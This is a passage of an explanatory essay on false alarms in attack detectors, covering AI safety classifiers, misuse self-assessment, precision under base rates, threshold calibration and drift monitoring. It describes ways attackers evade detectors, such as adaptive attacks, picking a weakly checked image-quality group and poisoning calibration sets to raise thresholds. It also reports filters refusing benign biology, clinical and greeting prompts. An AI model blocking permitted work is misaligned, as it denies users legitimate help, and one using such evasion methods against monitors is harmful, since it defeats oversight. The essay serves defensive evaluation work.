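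Anthropic has not quantified that increase. It lists debugging as an example of benign use, so these are false alarms by its definition as well as the user's. Developers faced them because of a safeguard against a technique that, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

### Checking conversations afterwards

An alarm does not have to interrupt anyone. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, names the type of harm, explains its judgement in a sentence and gives the case a priority for human review.

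In tests on Fable 5 at a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures compare self-assessment with the other classifier, not with verified cases of misuse. A novelist researching poisons therefore counts as a correct detection if both systems flag the conversation, while a real criminal whom only self-assessment catches counts as a false alarm. The second error is a realistic possibility, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

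A rate of 1% would be high for a filter that refuses requests, since it is twenty times the Constitutional Classifiers' rate of 0.05%. It is easier to accept here because the user has already received an answer. Reviewers can also use the priority score to start with the worst cases, and may never open most of the harmless ones.

False alarms reduce users' privacy and take up reviewers' time. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 flagged ones, and somebody may read a few of them. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to find and reduce false alarms. It logs every time a person looks at the data and does not use the data to train new models.

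### Who bears the cost?

The best-documented harm from false alarms is to biologists and clinicians. Until August 2026, Fable 5 was of little use for most biology and chemistry. Anthropic said the August update should improve its handling of lab results, symptoms and clinical tasks, among other things, so patients and doctors had evidently been running into the filter too. After the update, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

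Security staff can expect frequent switches even when their work is defensive. Approved organisations can avoid them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites those doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. A hospital or a large security firm can probably manage the paperwork more easily than a student or a volunteer who maintains free software, so people without an institution behind them are likely to bear part of the burden.

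Evidence of harm to individuals is mostly anecdotal. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation. He reported that Fable 5's filter switched models at the start of essentially every session on his account, including one where he had typed only "hello!". He wrote that no files or program code had been loaded.

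His report shows that one person can repeatedly get a very odd false alarm. It can't show how common such alarms are, and neither can the many similar reports from other users, because people rarely report a filter that works properly. The cause is also unclear. The filters read saved memories as well as new messages, so notes about disease research could have set them off, although nobody seems to have confirmed this.

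Nobody seems to have measured how false alarms in AI assistants affect people with old phones or slow connections. Detectors of altered pixels may flag these users' images more often, because cheap cameras produce more noise and apps may compress images heavily to save data. The crop detector of Kim and colleagues flagged most of the heavily compressed real images. If an assistant refused every image that such a detector flagged, people with poor equipment could lose almost all access to its image features, while people with new phones would hardly notice the detector. A filter based only on an image's meaning should treat both groups alike, unless the image is too poor for the filter to identify its content correctly.

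## When is the added security worth the false alarms?

A detector is worth using when it prevents more harm than its false alarms cause. That depends on how common attacks are, how much harm a missed attack or a false alarm does, and whether the detector still works when attackers know about it.

### How many alarms are real?

Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, follows from Bayes' rule:

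precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Here π is the base rate, the share of all inputs that are attacks. The numerator is the share of inputs that are attacks and set off the alarm. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and set it off.

Suppose a photo service receives a million images a day, ten of them attacks, and uses VoteAlign, the detector that raised no false alarms on satellite images. Wan and Yang found that on ordinary photographs VoteAlign caught 99.97% of attacks and flagged 27 of 100,000 harmless images, an FPR of 0.027%. At those rates, it would catch about ten attacks a day and raise about 270 false alarms, so its precision would be about 3.6%. A detector with an FPR of 5% would raise about 50,000 false alarms a day.

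The table gives the precision at other base rates, assuming the same detection rate throughout.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | FPR 0.027% | FPR 1% | FPR 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in a million | 3.6% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 79% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 97% | 50% | 17% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.97% | 99% | 95% |

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, as in the last row, where even a 5% FPR looks harmless. Nobody seems to have published reliable figures on how common adversarial images are in ordinary traffic, so an operator has to guess which row applies.

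The 0.027% false alarm rate also comes from clean photographs. If 1% of the service's uploads had a distortion that made the detector flag 5% of them (both figures are invented), they would add 500 false alarms a day. Precision would fall to about 1.3%, and the distorted images would cause almost two-thirds of the false alarms.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the base-rate argument to programs that watch computer networks for break-ins. In its example, a small network has 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a program that catches both needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real. The detection rate matters much less. If the program catches only 70% of intrusions at the lower FPR, precision falls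 from 66% to 58%.

Axelsson expected operators to start ignoring such a program, even if they had time to check every alarm. He relied on studies of people who run power stations and paper mills, since he had no experiments from computer security. Those studies suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false.

Newer security tools for AI have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested filters for prompt injections, the hidden instructions described earlier. The better of two filters ranked injections above harmless text almost perfectly, but its precision fell from 89.3% to 7.0% when the share of injections dropped from one input in ten to one in a thousand.

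Precision also depends on which harmless inputs a test includes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector for AI agents under an attacker's control. The detector had an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of cases were attacks, its precision was 11.7% if the rest were ordinary cases and 3.9% if they were all difficult harmless cases.

An operator can raise precision by requiring a second check to confirm each alarm. VoteAlign works this way, and Wan and Yang found that its second check removed 61.9% of the false alarms, while the average number of missed attacks rose only from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066. Other ways of combining detectors can increase false alarms. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which studies detectors of AI-made images, a combined system had 9.4 times the FPR of a single detector. If 1% of images were AI-made, the combined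 system's precision would be 12.8%, compared with 56.5% for the single detector.

Another option is to check fewer inputs. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) suggests limiting some checks for deepfake calls to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of calls. Suppose that nine of the photo service's ten daily attacks target its 10,000 identity checks. Running VoteAlign on those images alone would give about three false alarms and nine real ones a day, but would miss the tenth attack.

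### Weighing a missed attack against a false alarm

A detector with low precision can still be worth using. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a trial in which a company screened the software packages it used for malicious code. The researchers chose a threshold that had given an FPR of 10% in an earlier test. No attack occurred in the 37 days, so all 46 alarms were false. But there were only 1.24 alarms a day, which the researchers estimate an engineer could check in a few minutes. Axelsson doubted that people who never see a real attack would keep checking alarms carefully, and the trial was too short to show whether they would.

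A better test compares costs. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, combined detection rates with the costs of mistakes to find the best way to run one detector or a pair. Applied to images, a simple version of the idea is that a detector pays when

Cₘ · π · G > C_f · (1 − π) · L

Here Cₘ is the cost of a missed attack and C_f the cost of a false alarm. G is the accuracy gained on attacked images, and L is the accuracy lost on harmless ones. The detector breaks even when

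π / (1 − π) = (C_f / Cₘ) · (L / G)

Yun and colleagues give the figures needed for L and G. They count a harmless image as a success if the classifier labels it correctly and the detector lets it through, and an attacked image as a success if the classifier labels it correctly or the detector flags it. Without a detector, their classifier correctly labeled 92.49% of clean images and 25.75% of images altered by the one-step attack. With the detector at a 1% FPR, the success rates were 91.77% and 71.43%.

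The detector therefore lost 0.72 points on clean images and gained 45.68 on attacked ones. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the break-even value of π / (1 − π) is 0.72 / 45.68, or about 0.016, so the detector is worth using only if more than about 1.6% of inputs are attacks. The table repeats the calculation for two other settings and for a missed attack that is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm.

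| FPR | Points lost on clean images | Points gained on attacked images | Break-even share of attacks, equal costs | Break-even share, missed attack 100 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.72 | 45.68 | 1.6% | 0.016% |
| 5% | 3.96 | 65.79 | 5.7% | 0.060% |
| 10% | 7.89 | 71.51 | 9.9% | 0.11% |

If a false alarm were ten times as harmful as a missed attack, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would break even only once attacks made up about 14% of inputs.

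For the photo service with ten attacks in a million images, the detector at a 1% FPR is worth using only if a missed attack does at least about 1,600 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm makes a user spend ten seconds sending another photograph, a missed attack would have to do as much harm as wasting about 4.4 hours of somebody's time. A missed attack could easily do that much harm at a bank checking identities, but it would be unlikely to in an app that sorts holiday pictures.

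These break-even points compare each setting with having no detector. Moving from a 1% FPR to 5% would lose a further 3.24 points on clean images and gain 20.11 on attacked ones. If errors on clean and attacked images are equally harmful, the move is worthwhile only if more than about 14% of inputs are attacks.

The method that Yun and colleagues suggest for choosing a setting leaves out the option of having no detector. It selects the setting with the highest guaranteed minimum overall accuracy, which is an FPR of 1% when at most 1% of inputs are attacks. But if exactly 1% are attacks, the system succeeds on 91.57% of all inputs, while the classifier alone would be right on 91.82%.

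The loss of 0.72 points at a 1% FPR excludes alarms on images the classifier would have misclassified anyway. If every alarm on a harmless image counts as a loss, as it does when the system blocks uploads, L is 1 point and the break-even share rises to about 2.1%.

Noisy images raise the break-even share further. With its threshold set for a 5% FPR, the same detector flagged 35% of images with heavy random noise. If a tenth of harmless images were that noisy, the break-even share could rise from 5.7% to as much as 9.7% when both kinds of error are weighted equally. The upper figure assumes that the classifier would have labelled every flagged noisy image correctly.

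### Is the protection real?

The gains above are for attacks designed to fool only the classifier. An adaptive attack tries to fool the detector too. If it succeeds, the detector adds little security but still raises just as many false alarms.

Florian Tramèr offers a general reason for doubt in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He treats the detector and classifier as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust up to a distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version of it within that distance. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a system could build a classifier that never rejects anything and is equally robust up to ε/2. Given an image that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2, the new classifier works as follows:

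1. It runs the original system and, if the system accepts the image, uses its label.
2. If the system rejects the image, it searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts.
3. It uses the label of the image it finds.

The search has to succeed because the system accepts the clean original, which is within ε/2. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the system correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance.

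A false alarm breaks this argument. If the system rejects the clean original, the search may find nothing, and the new classifier has to guess. Tramèr therefore counts false alarms as errors and uses a cautious upper limit:

error under attack ≤ FPR + share of attacks missed + error on clean images

One CIFAR-10 detector had an FPR of up to 20% and missed up to 19% of attacks, and its classifier was wrong on 5% of clean images. These add up to 44%, which implies a classifier that is right on at least 56% of images attacked at half the distance. The best such classifier Tramèr knew of was right on 10%. A detector that catches more attacks by flagging more harmless images gains little by this measure, since the extra false alarms add to the total.

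Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. Several of the detectors described earlier were among the 14:

| Detector | Images | Implied accuracy at half the distance | Best known classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood measure of Ma and colleagues | Handwritten digits | At least 99% | 72% |
| Distance measure of Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | At least 81% | 59% |
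| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | At least 67% | 54% |
| Noise test of Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | At least 7% | 5% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | At least 66% | 79% |

Either the 12 detectors were accidental breakthroughs in classification or their results were overstated. Tramèr's proof doesn't show which, but he thinks overstated results are more likely, mainly because most of the tests used attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector.

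Detectors could still be useful despite the proof. The proof's classifier, which is built from a detector, is impractical because searching every nearby image is far too slow. Nobody knows whether unlimited computing time would make robust classification easier. If it would, a good detector could exist without a practical breakthrough in robust classification. However, Tramèr points to evidence that the main obstacle is a shortage of data, which more computing wouldn't fix. The proof also requires a proper measure of distance, so it doesn't cover attacks that replace a patch of the image.

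Detection may also protect against attacks twice as large. Among systems with mathematically guaranteed results on CIFAR-10, one classifier was right on 39% of images under any attack of size up to 4/255, and one detector achieved 37% for attacks of up to 8/255.

Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a robust classifier becomes a detector if it rejects every image that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. The best CIFAR-10 classifier he cites was right on 79% of images under attacks of up to 4/255. The resulting detector would work against attacks of up to 8/255, but it would falsely reject or mislabel the other 21% of images even when nobody had attacked them.

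Many detectors that looked strong when their designers published them later failed against adaptive attacks. Yun and colleagues tested their own detector this way. Against a repeated-step attack that ignored the detector, the system succeeded on 99.27% of attacked images at a 5% FPR. When the attack also tried to lower the detector's score, the success rate was between 20.72% and 23.39%, depending on how much weight the attack gave to each aim. (The second test covered only images that the classifier had labelled correctly beforehand.)

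If a false alarm is as harmful as a missed attack, this raises the break-even share of attacks from about 3.7% to roughly 15%. An operator could regain some protection by lowering the threshold, but this would cause many more false alarms. When the system flagged half of all harmless images, it succeeded on 69% to 75% of the adaptive attacks.

Defenders can adapt too, and that can also cause false alarms. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested a detector that protects AI agents from malicious pop-ups on websites. Retraining it on the attacks cut their success rate against one agent from 91.5% to zero, but raised the detector's false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups from 1.1% to 38.9%. If a missed attack and a false alarm are equally harmful, the retrained version beats the original only when more than about 29% of pop-ups are malicious. On a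 second type of agent, the false-alarm rate rose to 76.7%. These harmless pop-ups closely resembled the malicious ones, so false alarms may be much rarer on ordinary web pages.

Detectors with a mathematical guarantee against cleverer attacks can still raise false alarms. One detector in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) caught nearly every attack within its budget, but had a false positive rate of 16% to 100% at the larger budgets. Another caught 69% to 96% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 7.5% to 70%. The paper assumes that services using the detectors already have a workable fallback for refused inputs.

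### What can an imperfect detector still do?

Defenders reply that a detector can be useful even if some attackers evade it. They say it can make attacks harder, work alongside other defences, and trigger responses mild enough that false alarms matter less.

Some evidence suggests that detectors make attacks harder. To beat the detector of Yun and colleagues, an attacker must both fool the classifier and keep the layer-mismatch score low. In 99.8% of 1,000 successful attacks, the changes that would best achieve one aim worked against those that would best achieve the other. The adaptive attack usually succeeded anyway, but it needed full knowledge of the classifier and detector. An attack that could only send images to the classifier and observe its outputs cut the undefended classifier's accuracy to 5.54% with 1,000 queries per image. With the detector added, the system succeeded on 97.62%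 of images, though this attack didn't try to avoid detection.

If a detector deters attackers, its precision falls because fewer of its alarms are real. A perfect deterrent would have a precision of zero, as in the software trial. The cost rule should therefore use the share of inputs that would be attacks without the detector, which is even harder to estimate than the share with it.

The case for combining a detector with other defenses is mixed. Yun and colleagues added their detector to classifiers trained on adversarial images, which are harder to fool. Under an adaptive attack, one such classifier was right on 55.88% of images, and adding the detector raised the success rate to 83.08%. However, the two defenses shared some weaknesses. The detector caught 73% of all the attacks but, by calculation, only about 62% of those that fooled the classifier. Training on adversarial images can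 also lower accuracy on clean ones, so harmless users may face more classification errors as well as false alarms.

A false alarm does less harm when the response to it is mild. Ho and colleagues give the example of calling back to confirm a large bank transfer, which may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would. Under the cost rule, if the response burdens harmless users a tenth as much, the detector becomes worthwhile at roughly a tenth of the base rate.

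But a mild response to alarms may also let an attacker keep trying. Suppose each attack has a 1% chance of getting past the detector and the service asks for another image after every alarm. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Suspending an account after three alarms would cut that to about 3% per account, but it would also lock out a harmless user whose old phone takes pictures that set off the alarm every time.

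## How should a detection threshold be set?

After using the cost rule to choose a target false-positive rate (FPR), an operator has to find the threshold score that produces it. Operators usually run the detector on a calibration set, a collection of harmless images not used to train it, and set the threshold near the top of those images' scores. If they choose a score that 5% of the calibration images exceed, the true FPR may still be higher than 5%, because a different calibration set would have given a slightly different threshold.

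In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) generated 1,000 artificial datasets and used each one to set a threshold that at most 5% of its ordinary points exceeded. Because the data were artificial, they could calculate each threshold's true false positive rate. It was above 5% about half the time, and cross-validation did no better.

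### The conformal rule

Yun and colleagues use the conformal rule, which guarantees that the FPR meets the target on average. It sorts the n calibration scores from lowest to highest and uses the k-th as the threshold:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the target FPR, and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 100 calibration images and a 5% target, k is 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, rounded up to 96. A new harmless image is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it lands in the top five, which has a probability of 5/101, or 4.95%.

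If k is larger than n, no calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold, and the detector can never raise an alarm. A 0.1% false alarm target therefore needs at least 999 calibration images, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest score in the set.

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. With a single set of 999 images, the true FPR has a 37% chance of being above 0.1% and a 5% chance of being above 0.3%.

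### The Neyman-Pearson rule

Tong and colleagues limit that risk with the Neyman-Pearson rule. It chooses the smallest k for which

Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of n, and δ is the risk that the operator accepts of the true FPR exceeding α. A δ of 0.05 gives 95% confidence.

The formula compares the chosen threshold with a perfect one, which exactly a fraction α of all harmless images would exceed. The chosen threshold is too low if at least k of the n calibration scores fall below the perfect threshold. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, and the sum is the probability that at least k do.

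Even the highest calibration score carries a risk of (1 − α)ⁿ, so the rule works only if

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, a 5% false alarm target requires 59 images and a 0.1% target requires 2,995. The table compares the two rules for a 5% target, using 95% confidence for the Neyman-Pearson rule.

| Calibration images | Rank used, conformal | Rank used, Neyman-Pearson | Average FPR, conformal | Average FPR, Neyman-Pearson |
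|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 99 | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 951 | 962 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 5,000 | 4,751 | 4,776 | 5.0% | 4.5% |

The Neyman-Pearson threshold is higher than the conformal one, so it misses more attacks, although the difference shrinks as the calibration set grows. A company that sets separate thresholds for 500 clinics and cares mostly about the total number of false alarms could reasonably use the conformal rule. A single clinic has only one threshold, so it may prefer the extra confidence of the Neyman-Pearson rule.

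Both rules work even for a detector that scores images at random, which would catch only about 5% of attacks at a 5% target.

The rules also assume that future harmless images will resemble the calibration set, and that the calibration images were drawn independently from the same source. Three thousand frames from one video share a camera and a scene, so their scores tend to be high or low together. They probably give a much less reliable estimate of the FPR than 3,000 unrelated photographs would.

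### How many calibration images are enough?

Using CIFAR-10, Yun and colleagues measured the effect of calibration-set size. After they finished building the detector, they drew calibration sets of different sizes from a pool of 5,000 harmless images and used each set to choose a threshold, aiming for a 5% FPR. They drew 100 sets for each size below 5,000 and checked every threshold on a separate, fixed set of 5,000 images.

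| Calibration images | Average FPR | Standard deviation (points) | FPR that 5% of sets exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.25% | 2.00 | 8.32% |
| 250 | 5.04% | 1.17 | 7.04% |
| 500 | 5.50% | 0.89 | 7.12% |
| 1,000 | 5.31% | 0.59 | 6.20% |
| 2,500 | 5.51% | 0.25 | 5.76% |
| 5,000 | 5.58% | – | – |

With 100 images, the average false positive rate was close to the target, but an unlucky operator could have had a rate above 8%. With 1,000 images, most rates were within about one percentage point of the target.

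The larger sets look more reliable in this table than they are. Two sets of 2,500 from a pool of 5,000 share about half their images, so their thresholds are bound to be similar. With fresh images each time, the theoretical standard deviation at that size is about 0.44 points instead of 0.25. Larger sets also contain more of the same pool, so their averages drift towards 5.58% instead of 5%, a gap small enough to be chance.

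Yun and colleagues also varied the number of calibration images in their side analysis with the simplified score. With 100 images, the average FPR was 6.13%, more than the conformal rule should allow, probably because they also used those images to standardise the scores. The rule's guarantee holds only if the scoring method is final before anyone looks at the calibration images. With 500 or more images, the average FPR was within 0.1 percentage points of 5%.

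Stricter targets require far more data, because only the few highest scores determine the threshold. For a 0.1% target, the Neyman-Pearson rule uses the highest of 3,000 scores, so one odd photograph can set the threshold. Wan and Yang calibrated their detector, VoteAlign, on different sets of images. With 3,000 images the FPR ranged from 0.007% to 0.036%, and with 20,000 it ranged from 0.024% to 0.031%. The average rose slightly, from 0.021% to 0.026%, because a smaller safety margin was needed with more data.

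### Two checks that must agree

If a harmless image scores higher than an attack, no threshold on that score can spare the image and catch the attack. VoteAlign therefore adds a second check. It works in four steps:

1. Three small networks each read CLIP's internal activations and give the image a score.
2. The detector puts the three scores on a common scale, using their typical level and spread on harmless images, and averages them.
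3. It compares the average with a threshold set by the Neyman-Pearson rule.
4. If the average is above the threshold, a separate linear classifier checks the same activations. The alarm goes off only if this classifier also labels the image an attack.

Two of the three networks got extra training on the hardest harmless images, the 1% with the highest scores. The second check can cancel an alarm but never raise one, so the Neyman-Pearson guarantee for the average score also holds for the whole detector.

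Wan and Yang set the threshold on 50,000 harmless ImageNet photographs, with a target false alarm rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence, and tested it on 100,000 others. Their detector, VoteAlign, raised 27 false alarms, and the best rival, TTP, raised 89. Of 3,066 repeated-step attacks, VoteAlign missed one (99.97% caught) and TTP missed 136 (95.56% caught). Against another type of repeated-step attack, which uses a different measure of the classifier's error, VoteAlign caught 99.48% and TTP caught 59.08%.

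The comparison somewhat favours VoteAlign because its networks had trained on 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images, whereas TTP does not learn from attacks. Those attacked images were made with the same general method and the same limit on pixel changes as the ones in the main test.

It is also unclear how much of the success comes from requiring two checks to agree. Wan and Yang rebuilt the detector ten times and, after seeing the results, looked for the best settings that kept false alarms to 30 or fewer per 100,000. Of 3,066 attacks, VoteAlign then missed an average of 1.7, the averaged score alone missed 3.0, and the linear classifier alone missed 0.9. These small differences give little reason to prefer VoteAlign to a simple linear classifier with a well-chosen threshold.

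All of the attacks targeted CLIP, not the detector. The detector of Yun and colleagues did about as well against such attacks, but usually failed when the attack also targeted the detector. An attacker who knows about VoteAlign has to fool CLIP and get past only one of the two checks, because the alarm goes off only when both checks flag the image. This rule reduces false alarms but could make evasion easier. The Neyman-Pearson guarantee would still hold, since it covers only harmless images.

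### A threshold chosen by raw counts

Kim and colleagues made an instructive mistake in their entry for the ImageCLEF deepfake contest, where a false alarm is a real image labelled as fake. They used two deepfake classifiers and called an image fake if either gave a probability above 0.5. To catch fakes that scored 0.5 or below on both classifiers, they also called an image fake if both probabilities were above a lower cut-off.

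To choose that cut-off, they tried four values on 5,000 fakes and 2,000 real images, and subtracted the extra false alarms from the extra fakes caught. The extra rule reduces total errors when the share of fakes is above the figure in the last column below, which is calculated from their counts.

| Cut-off | Extra fakes caught | Extra real images flagged | Difference | Break-even share of fakes |
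|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 825 (16.5%) | 392 (19.6%) | 433 | 54% |
| 0.06 | 578 (11.6%) | 173 (8.7%) | 405 | 43% |
| 0.10 | 356 (7.1%) | 94 (4.7%) | 262 | 40% |
| 0.30 | 74 (1.5%) | 13 (0.7%) | 61 | 31% |

The team chose 0.04 because it had the largest difference. But at that cut-off the rule flagged a larger share of the real images than of the fakes, and it looked useful only because 71% of the calibration images were fake. With equal numbers of each, the rule would have flagged more real images than fakes at 0.04, and 0.06 would have been the best of the four cut-offs. If only one image in five were fake, none of the four would have been worth using.

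Kim and colleagues later identified the mistake. They recommend comparing rates instead of counts, and expect that better thresholds alone would have raised their overall accuracy above 90%. That seems optimistic, because at the rates in the table, adding the rule would lower accuracy on an equal mix of real and fake images by only about 1.5 points. The entry misjudged roughly half of the contest's real images, so most of those errors must have had another cause. The original cut-off of 0.5 may have been a poor fit for the contest's photographs. One of the two classifiers also had an average AUROC of only 0.81 on altered faces, which changing the threshold cannot improve.

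The conformal and Neyman-Pearson rules avoid the counting mistake because they use only harmless images, so the number of attacks in the developer's collection doesn't affect the threshold. The developer still has to decide what FPR is acceptable, which depends on how common attacks are.

### Separate thresholds for different images

A single threshold can meet its target false positive rate overall and still be unfair to some users. Suppose 90% of harmless uploads are sharp and 10% are heavily compressed. If the detector flags 1% of the sharp ones and 41% of the compressed ones, its overall false positive rate is 5%.

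The crop detector of Kim and colleagues gave false alarms on compressed images. They suggest calibrating it separately for different levels of image quality, but haven't tested this.

Separate thresholds need much more data, because every group needs a full calibration set. With six quality levels, a 0.1% target and 95% confidence for each, the Neyman-Pearson rule needs 6 × 2,995 = 17,970 images. Even then, the chance that all six thresholds meet the target could be as low as 74%. To get 95% confidence in all six together, an operator can divide the accepted risk by six, which raises the total to 28,716 images. Less strict targets need fewer images. A hospital with three scanners and a 5% target would need 59 suitable scans from each, or 177 in all.

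Setting the same false-positive rate for every group of images doesn't protect them all equally. Harmless compressed images tend to score higher than other harmless images on a detector like the crop detector, so they need a higher threshold to keep the same rate, and more attacks will score below it and be missed. The median-filter detector would also catch far fewer attacks on compressed images than on others at the same false-positive rate.

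An attacker who knows this can save the attacked image at quality 80 and get the weaker check. Compression spoils some attacks, but Kim and colleagues designed their contest attack to survive it. If attackers can choose their group, the relevant detection rate is the lowest among the groups they can enter, and the average over all groups will overstate the detector's performance.

Grouping images by something the sender can't easily change is therefore safer. For example, a hospital knows which of its scanners produced a scan if the scan arrives directly over its own network. JPEG quality and the camera name stored in a photograph's file are both easy to change. A website could recompress every upload to the same quality before checking it, so that attackers couldn't choose the quality, but it would lose the better detection on sharp images. Asking for a clearer copy of poor images would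 keep that advantage but make uploading harder for people with old phones.

### When the images change

A threshold can become outdated when a phone maker changes its camera software or a website starts compressing images more. The operator has to notice the change and then reset the threshold on harmless images of the new kind. This usually brings the FPR back to its target, as it did for pixelated photographs and satellite images, but it can also cause the detector to miss more attacks.

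Watching the alarm rate is a simple start, but a rise could come from more attacks, different harmless images, or chance. An operator who tests for a change every day, with a 5% risk of a false result each time, should expect about 18 false results a year.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, describe a monitor that limits the risk over its whole lifetime. It ranks each new score against a fixed set of n calibration scores. If nothing has changed, the chance that the t-th new score lands in place j is

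(1 + Nⱼ) / (n + t)

where Nⱼ is the number of earlier new scores that landed there. A place that has already received many scores probably covers a wide gap between two calibration scores, so it is likely to receive more.

The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on where the next score will land, adjusting its bets as it goes. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The monitor therefore reports a change if the stake reaches 20.

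The calibration set has to stay fixed. Older methods add each new image to it, so after the inputs change, the new kind of image gradually comes to count as normal. Kuang and Xia compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 images with 15 severe distortions, using the classifier's uncertainty as the score. With 50 calibration images, their monitor detected the change in 80% of trials within 20 distorted images, while an older method needed 40 to reach the same rate. With 20 calibration images, their monitor needed 28 distorted images and the older method needed 176.

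In that test, every image was severely distorted from the start. A change in one phone model might affect only a tenth of uploads, making the average shift in rank about a tenth as large. By Kuang and Xia's formula, the monitor would then need at least a hundred times as many images to detect the change. It may also never detect it, because a small calibration set gives only an imprecise estimate of normal scores. They prove that if scores follow a bell curve and shift by a tenth of a standard deviation, a monitor with this kind of guarantee and 50 calibration images has at most about a 17% chance of detecting the shift, however long it runs. With 1,000 calibration images, the limit is about 94%.

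A monitor that bets only on scores being generally higher or lower will miss a change that makes both extremes more common. If scores follow a bell curve and their standard deviation grows by half, an FPR of 5% rises to about 14%, although the average score stays the same. In simulations of that change, such a monitor almost never detected it within 1,000 observations, while a version that split its stake between two kinds of bet almost always did.

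A monitor doesn't show whether attackers caused the change, so somebody has to look at the new images before using them to reset the threshold.

### Attacks in the calibration set

Operators often take their calibration images from ordinary traffic, which may include unnoticed attacks. Suppose 30 of 1,000 calibration images are attacks, and these have the highest scores. With a 5% target, the conformal rule sets a threshold that 49 of the images exceed. Thirty of those are attacks, so the FPR falls to about 2%. With a 1% target, the threshold falls among the attacks' scores, and about two-thirds of similar attacks would then pass without an alarm.

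This failure is hard to spot because users see fewer false alarms, so the detector seems to have improved. A system is particularly vulnerable if it automatically resets its threshold every week to flag a fixed share of recent uploads. An attacker could send it many obvious attacks one week to raise the threshold for the next.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured the effect with unusual images instead of attacks. Their normal images came from CIFAR-10 and their outliers from six other datasets, including handwritten digits and textures. They compared three ways of handling a contaminated calibration set: leaving it unchanged, deleting the *n* top-scoring images, where *n* is the number of outliers, and deleting only the outliers that someone identified by labeling the 50 top-scoring images. The target FPR was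 1%.

| Outliers in the calibration set | FPR, left alone | FPR, top scores deleted | FPR, 50 images labelled | Extra outliers caught with labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 52% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 79% |

The last column compares labelling with leaving the set alone. Deleting the top scores without checking them also removes high-scoring normal images, which lowers the threshold too far. Labelling 50 images worked much better. Using those labels to build a small clean set from 50 random images failed, because a 1% target needs at least 99 images. With only 50, the detector never raised an alarm.

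*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects the Neyman-Pearson rule for mislabelled data by choosing a lower-ranked score as the threshold, while still keeping the true false positive rate below the target with high probability.

Adversarial images are harder to label than handwritten digits, because a person may see nothing wrong with them. A reviewer could look for images that don't match the classifier's answer, such as a panda labelled "gibbon", but this would also turn up the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Tracing where each image came from may be more reliable. A smaller set from a trusted source, such as photographs taken by the operator's own staff, avoids the labelling problem, but it must be large enough for the target false alarm rate and similar enough to what users send.

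Attackers could also try to cause more false alarms, perhaps hoping that the operator will switch the detector off, by planting images with unusually low scores to pull the threshold down. The formula of Bashari and colleagues suggests that this is much less effective. If a tenth of the calibration images were planted this way, an FPR of 5% would rise only to about 5.6%.

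## How should false alarms be tested and reported?

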